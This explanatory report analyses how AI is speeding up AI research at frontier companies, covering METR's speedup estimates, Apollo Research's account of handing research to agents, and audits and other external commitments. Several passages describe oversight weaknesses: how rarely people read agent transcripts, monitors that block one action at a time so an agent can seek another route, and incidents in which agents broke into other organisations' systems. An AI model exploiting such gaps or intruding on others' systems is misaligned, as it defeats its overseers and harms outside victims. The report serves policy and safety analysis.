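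The result depends heavily on the elasticity. Demirer and colleagues estimated an elasticity of 0.25 for how easily AI output can replace human effort in software production. With that value and equal weights, eight times the code raises output by only 26%. Kwa's conclusion therefore holds only if researchers are good at turning extra code into results, even when their time for other work is limited. That seems more realistic for a researcher who can use a new tool the same afternoon than for a company that has to persuade customers to install it.

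Neither version of the calculation separates friction from diminishing returns. If reviewers delay half of the new code, its value falls, and the elasticity estimated from the totals would be lower. The same estimate could come from a team that reviews everything within minutes but has run out of useful programs to write.

By a rough calculation, friction has to explain only a small part of the gap. Staff reported a 12-fold gain in October but half that a few months earlier, so the calculation starts from 6. METR's survey found a median speed gain of 3 times and a value gain of at most 2 times, so dividing by 1.5 to remove low-value work leaves a gain of 4 times. If Anthropic's example of how progress works is right, a doubling of progress implies that research became about 3 times as fast, so friction would only have to explain the difference between 3 and 4.

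Exaggeration, diminishing returns and friction together account for only the difference between 4 and 3. If staff overstated their gains by a third, that alone explains the difference, and friction had no effect. If their estimates were accurate and returns didn't diminish, removing friction would make research about 1.3 times as fast.

The uncertainty in METR's estimate matters more than any of these adjustments. If progress is only 1.3 times as fast as before, research is 1.6 times as fast, and removing the unexplained losses would speed it up by a further factor of 2.5. If progress is 3 times as fast, research is 5 times as fast and no loss is left unexplained. The measures of uplift are therefore compatible with very little friction and with friction that wastes more than half of what AI could contribute. They do rule out the simplest argument for large friction, that friction explains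 the whole gap between 12 and 2.

### Whether faster research leads to even faster research

A speedup of two or three times would be important but manageable if it grew no further. METR thinks there is a significant risk that it will keep growing, because better models help build the next ones. In July, METR published a note by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham about a new paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to make the acceleration sustain itself.

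Progress accelerates if each new generation of models speeds up research by more than the required work grows. Suppose each generation makes research 25% faster, but the next takes 10% more work because researchers have already found the easiest improvements. Each generation then takes 88% as long as the one before (1.10/1.25). If the first takes 12 months, the sixth takes about six.

Friction reduces how much each new model speeds up research. If it removes half of the gain, each new model makes research only 12.5% faster, and each generation takes about 98% as long as the last, so the sixth takes nearly 11 months. If friction removes two thirds of the gain, each generation takes slightly longer than the one before.

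A friction that slows AI research only a little today could still determine whether AI progress accelerates, if the friction grows with AI's capabilities. Delays from human review grow this way when the number of reviewers stays the same, and so do delays from decisions that only a few executives can make. By contrast, if security checks add a fixed month to each generation of models while the rest of the work keeps getting faster, progress continues to accelerate until that month takes up most of the cycle.

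Some forecasters expect the acceleration to continue. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's figures on how much research Claude leads and found that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. This assumes that staff will hand over the remaining work as readily as they handed over the first quarter, but they may not, since people have kept control of the most expensive runs and the decisions that are hardest to reverse. METR's data can't settle this. They show that progress accelerated while the frictions were in place, but they cover only a year, and for most of that year people still directed most of the research.

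### Anthropic's own estimate

In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" (Brinsa, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, 2026). This compares the speed of research with what it would be without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs*, 2026), whereas METR's November estimate compares the speed of progress with that of an earlier period. Both could be true, since AI may have made progress 1.6 times as fast while other causes accounted for the rest of the doubling.

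But METR also read the private version of the August report, in which Anthropic was less confident that its acceleration was below a factor of 2. The central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

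In its May review of the previous Risk Report, from February, METR (2026) made a related complaint. It wrote that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because the report overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. The August report did address acceleration. It still rated the risk from automated R&D as "low", but less confidently than before because the models had become too capable for Anthropic's best tests, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

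Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell a 1.97-fold speedup from a doubling. A doubling of progress is one of three conditions in the automated R&D threshold of Anthropic's safety policy. METR's assessment comes very close to a doubling and supports the other two conditions, that automation is plausibly a large part of the reason for the speedup and that progress seems likely to accelerate further. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but describes the investigation as her colleagues' work, wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed the threshold already.

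McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He didn't say whether he agrees about the threshold, and left that question to the report Anthropic has promised.

Anthropic could accept METR's numbers and still conclude that it hasn't crossed the threshold, because the policy uses a different baseline. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, which may have been unusually slow. The policy's baseline is the fastest progress from before AI contributed much to research. If that progress was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the acceleration is 1.6 times instead of 1.9.

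## Can AI companies remove these frictions at will?

AI companies wrote most of the rules that slow their use of AI, so they can usually change them without outside approval. Hospitals and law firms have much less freedom to change theirs.

### Who has to give permission

In the United States, clinical laboratories must analyse test samples whose correct results they don't know alongside patient samples, or face sanctions, as Pistillo and colleagues note. Buying an excellent AI system doesn't exempt a hospital laboratory from this requirement. Many medical devices also need clearance from the FDA before anyone can sell them, and hospitals can't grant that clearance. Section 6125 of California's Business and Professions Code allows only active licensees of the State Bar to practise law in the state, so a law firm couldn't have an AI agent represent clients in court even if it gave better advice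 than the firm's partners.

A manager at an AI company can let agents merge code without human approval by changing a setting. The closest federal equivalent to clearing a medical device is a voluntary review. Newsday reported that a 2026 executive order lets the government examine the most advanced AI systems for national security risks for up to a month before their public release, if the developers agree. The order applies to public releases, so it doesn't stop a company from using a new model in its own research.

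The five frictions differ in who can lift them and how quickly. The times in this table are rough estimates from how companies have behaved so far:

| Friction | Who can lift it | How soon | What they can't quickly change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code review | Engineering managers | Days | How much code people can understand |
| Security rules | Security staff and executives | Hours for a permission, weeks for a new research environment | The skill of attackers |
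| Competition for compute | Executives | Days to move chips between projects | The supply of chips and electricity |
| Safety policy | The chief executive, sometimes with the board | Days to months | Legal duties to publish a framework and follow it |
| Distrust of agents | Individual researchers | Weeks to months | The agents' record of mistakes |

Distrust is the hardest of these frictions to remove by order. Executives can tell researchers to let agents launch large training runs, but researchers who doubt the results will repeat the analysis, which brings back much of the delay.

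A safety policy is easier to change than its legal status suggests. California's SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework but lets the company amend it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law makes it hard to weaken a policy secretly, but a company can still do so openly, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause.

### Why each remaining human step costs more

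Companies may choose to keep frictions they could remove, but Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that competition will push companies to remove them. They use "Handoff" for the gradual delegation of all AI R&D to agents, starting with the work itself, then its review, and finally the decisions about what to do next.

The argument starts from Amdahl's law, which implies that removing one step shortens a project by a larger percentage when the other steps take less time. Suppose a senior researcher takes two days to approve each project. If the rest of the project takes 38 days, removing the approval shortens it from 40 days to 38, or by 5%. Once agents have cut the rest to six days, removing the approval shortens the project by 25%. If the rest takes only one day, removing it shortens the project from three days to one, or by 67%.

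In the last case, a competitor that doesn't require the approval can finish three projects while a company that does finishes one. AI companies also expect an early lead to last. Pistillo and colleagues quote Anthropic, which wrote in May 2026 that once models help to build their successors, an advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself". A company that believes this has a reason to drop the approval, even if it thinks the approval is useful and would like every company to keep it.

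The argument is weaker if a company has many projects at once, because researchers and chips can switch to another project during the two-day wait for approval. The company may then finish as many experiments as before, with each result arriving two days later. Approval reduces the number of experiments only if the senior researcher runs out of time, or if each experiment depends on the result of the one before, which is common in research. Ten such experiments in a row add 20 days of waiting.

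So far, companies have handed over the three parts in the order that Pistillo and colleagues describe. By November 2026, Claude wrote more than 90% of the code merged at Anthropic, up from more than 80% in May. Review is also moving quickly to agents, while decision-making has moved the least.

Apollo Research would benefit if companies and governments worried more about unchecked agents. It is building Watcher, a tool that monitors coding agents, and is shifting its work towards evaluating AI companies from the inside, according to Apollo Research's *Reducing the risk*. But most of the numbers in the Handoff report come from the AI companies, which have no obvious reason to make their human oversight look less thorough than it is.

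### How little of the agents' activity people check

The most striking of these numbers concern safety monitoring at Anthropic. AI monitors flag transcripts of agents' sessions, other software filters and summarises these, and people read a few of them. Anthropic published some of the figures, and Pistillo and colleagues inferred the rest:

| Figure | Origin |
|---|---|
| Monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week | Anthropic |
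| People read about 50 of these | Anthropic |
| Monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand | Anthropic |
| Agents produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week | Inference |
| People read 0.00005% to 0.0001% of all transcripts | Inference |
| OpenAI escalates 0.001% to 0.01% of its agents' coding sessions for review | Inference from OpenAI's figures |

The inferred total comes from dividing 100,000 by the share of transcripts that monitors flag. This gives 50 million if the share is two in a thousand, and 100 million if it is one in a thousand. Both the flag rate and the 100,000 are round numbers, and Anthropic's figures cover only its most-used internal platform. In their summary, Pistillo and colleagues make the more cautious claim that people review less than 0.01% of agents' activity. Even that figure counts only dedicated safety review. The 50 doesn't include an engineer who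 watches her own agent work or reads its results.

Reading a tiny share of transcripts can be enough if the filter works well. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 flagged transcripts show serious misbehaviour. If people read 50 a week at random, they would find a serious case about every 20 weeks. With a perfect filter, all 50 would be serious cases. It is unclear how close Anthropic's filter comes to this, because the company says it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the summaries and the human review.

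Pistillo and colleagues suggest measuring this by planting flaws, such as a code change with a hidden back door, and counting how many get past both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers. American law already requires similar tests in clinical laboratories and at airports, where the Transportation Security Administration shows security staff fake images of weapons on their X-ray screens. Apollo Research has tested the automatic monitors of Anthropic and OpenAI in this way, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

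These reviews hardly slow research, because people usually read the transcripts after the agent has finished. Reading more thoroughly would be expensive. If a person needed ten minutes for each flagged transcript, reading all 100,000 would take more than 400 people working full-time. Anthropic probably never had to decide against reading them all. A company can lose a human check without choosing to remove it if it adds agents much faster than reviewers.

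The shortage would matter most in an emergency. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that sets off 5,000 flags at once, which would take 100 weeks to clear at 50 a week. They concede that reviewers could work faster in an emergency, but expect that long delays would tempt companies to let agents respond to the flags themselves.

Pistillo and colleagues find that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions. They base this on the companies' published policies, which show who must approve a decision but not how much that person relies on an agent's advice. They forecast that agents may soon make such decisions themselves, and write that companies expect the whole handoff to agents to be complete between 2027 and 2028. But an agent that can do all of a researcher's work could still need a person's permission to start a large run.

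Companies also have little reason to remove that permission because of Amdahl's law. If a training run lasts 90 days and approval takes two, approval accounts for about 2% of the total time. The pressure to hand a decision over to AI is strongest when the work that follows is quick, but the largest runs still take months. That pressure would grow if companies learned to train frontier models in days.

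### Why companies may keep checks or add more

In the summer of 2026, AI companies responded to security incidents by adding restrictions, even though they were competing and their models were becoming more useful. Pistillo and colleagues list cases at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in which agents got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their work and tightened their security.

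But many of the lasting additions are automatic, such as monitors and classifiers that check what agents do without making them wait for a person. Companies can therefore add checks while handing research over to agents. Pistillo and colleagues explain that monitors generally block one action at a time, so an agent can keep looking for another way to reach the same goal. They add that blocking more aggressively would probably slow the work down.

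Fear of losing customers or investors may also preserve some checks. John Strand, who owns the security firm Black Hills Information Security, calls AI models going rogue "an actual business risk" in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. That is plausible, but he gives no example of an AI company losing business this way, and investors can punish a company for a late model as well as an unsafe one. Anthropic has told investors about its idea of requiring human approval for certain decisions, in a November filing for its planned share sale. Anthropic hasn't made a firm promise yet, but one in such a filing would be harder to drop than one in a blog post, because companies that sell shares to the public can face lawsuits over misleading statements.

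Politicians may be a bigger threat to AI companies than customers are. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote in the midterm elections. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies. Another serious incident would give Congress a reason to impose rules that the companies couldn't waive.

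Keeping some checks is also in a company's own interest, because mistakes take time to repair. Suppose a person needs a day to check each piece of work and finds a serious flaw in one out of ten. If the work is a software tool that would take 20 days to rebuild by hand, checking takes one day and saves two on average. Once agents can rebuild the tool in two days, checking saves only 0.2 days, and the company should stop checking. If the work is preparing a 30-day training run, checking saves three days on average. Faster agents don't change that, because the chips still need 30 days to repeat the run.

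Agents therefore increase the burden of human review, but they also make many of the mistakes it would catch easier to fix. This weakens the case for human review of ordinary code, while the case for reviewing large training runs remains strong. That fits company practice so far, since some teams have made human code review optional while executives still approve the biggest runs.

This calculation includes only the company's own losses. When an agent breaks into someone else's systems, the victim suffers much of the damage. A company that considers only its own losses will therefore drop some checks that are worth keeping. This is the main argument for having companies make commitments to outsiders.

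### What outsiders could make companies keep

Several such commitments appeared in 2026, but none of them yet gives an outsider the legal power to make a company keep a particular internal check. As of early December, they stood as follows:

| Commitment | Legally binding? | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | No law requires them, but the companies have signed agreements | Yes, on a small scale |
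| White House accord | No | Yes, as a voluntary promise since 29 September |
| Illinois's disclosure duties | Yes, once they start | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's safety framework and audit duties | Yes, once they start | From 1 January 2028 |
| Limit on compute for capabilities research | No | No, it is a proposal |

Embedded evaluators are outside researchers who work within an AI company. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as its own risk staff, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Employees can talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may then say publicly whether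 it thinks the redactions were justified.

An evaluator with this access can't order Anthropic to keep a human approval step but can tell the public if the company removes it, which makes it riskier to drop a check quietly. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which examiners work inside the largest banks. But bank examiners are backed by a regulator's legal powers, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, also quoted by Global Security Mag, doubts that six people can keep up with all the documents a frontier company produces.

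Anthropic's other evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, has closer ties to the company. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

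On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending six people for four months. It can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

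The companies have reasons to limit what evaluators publish. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* carries a Reuters report that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in early October because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports. Information that would help competitors is often what an evaluator needs to judge a risk. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the plan for METR's study of Anthropic's research speed originally included verifying how much compute the company gives to safety, but this check was dropped midway.

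The White House accord covers more companies but gives outsiders less access. Six companies signed it (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, they promised four layers of control: each company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses both, and an independent board committee makes sure the problems they find are fixed. If companies do all this, an executive who wanted to switch off a monitor would have to explain the decision to several groups. But the accord sets no common testing method and names no common auditor, so each company can decide how demanding its audit is.

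Illinois will be the first American state to require such audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the act goes further than the laws of California and New York by making large developers hire an independent auditor to check their compliance. The annual audits apply to frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the safety framework that these companies must publish has to cover risks from internal use of their models, so the law applies to the research stage as well as to public products.

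An audit makes it harder for a company to ignore its own written rules, but it doesn't stop the company from rewriting them, as long as the new version still meets the law's requirements. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. Only the state's attorney general can seek them, and they are capped at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, so $3 million would pay for roughly half an hour of it. The publicity from a failed audit would probably hurt a company more than the fine.

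Congress could still change this before the first audit. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers, including third-party audits. In November, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two main sponsors, published a summary of a new version that would let stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hadn't released the full text by the end of the month.

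These commitments all deal with how companies supervise their research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026), who both co-wrote *AI 2027*, propose a way to limit how much research companies do. A company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and which code and data it used. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research (anything that helps make models more capable) and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would verify them. In their example, the limit cuts capabilities research from 66% of a company's compute to 20% and raises the share that serves customers to 51%.

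That would cut the compute for capabilities research by about 70%. If labour stayed the same, the formula for labour and compute, with equal weights, gives a research speed of 47% of the earlier level at an elasticity of 0.5 and 60% at an elasticity of 2. But the limit also covers the chips that run the company's own research agents, so the company would lose labour too and research would slow further. Improving code review or internal approvals would not get around the limit.

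Companies could try to cheat, for example by using someone else's chips or labelling capabilities research as safety work. To discourage mislabelling, Dean and Larsen want companies to describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects that supposedly don't improve capabilities. They count work that improves both safety and capabilities as capabilities research, which closes a loophole but would also restrict some useful safety research. They admit that the basic version of their plan couldn't withstand determined cheating, but argue that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported using 20% for capabilities research could really be using 26%, nearly a third more than the limit allows.

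A limit on the share of compute used for capabilities research also loses its effect as the company adds chips. By OpenAI's figures, its computing capacity, measured in electrical power, roughly tripled from about 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to 1.9 in 2025. At that rate, a company that had to cut this share from 66% to 20% would be back to its original amount of research compute in about 13 months. To keep research from speeding up again, regulators would have to lower the share each year or limit the amount of compute instead.
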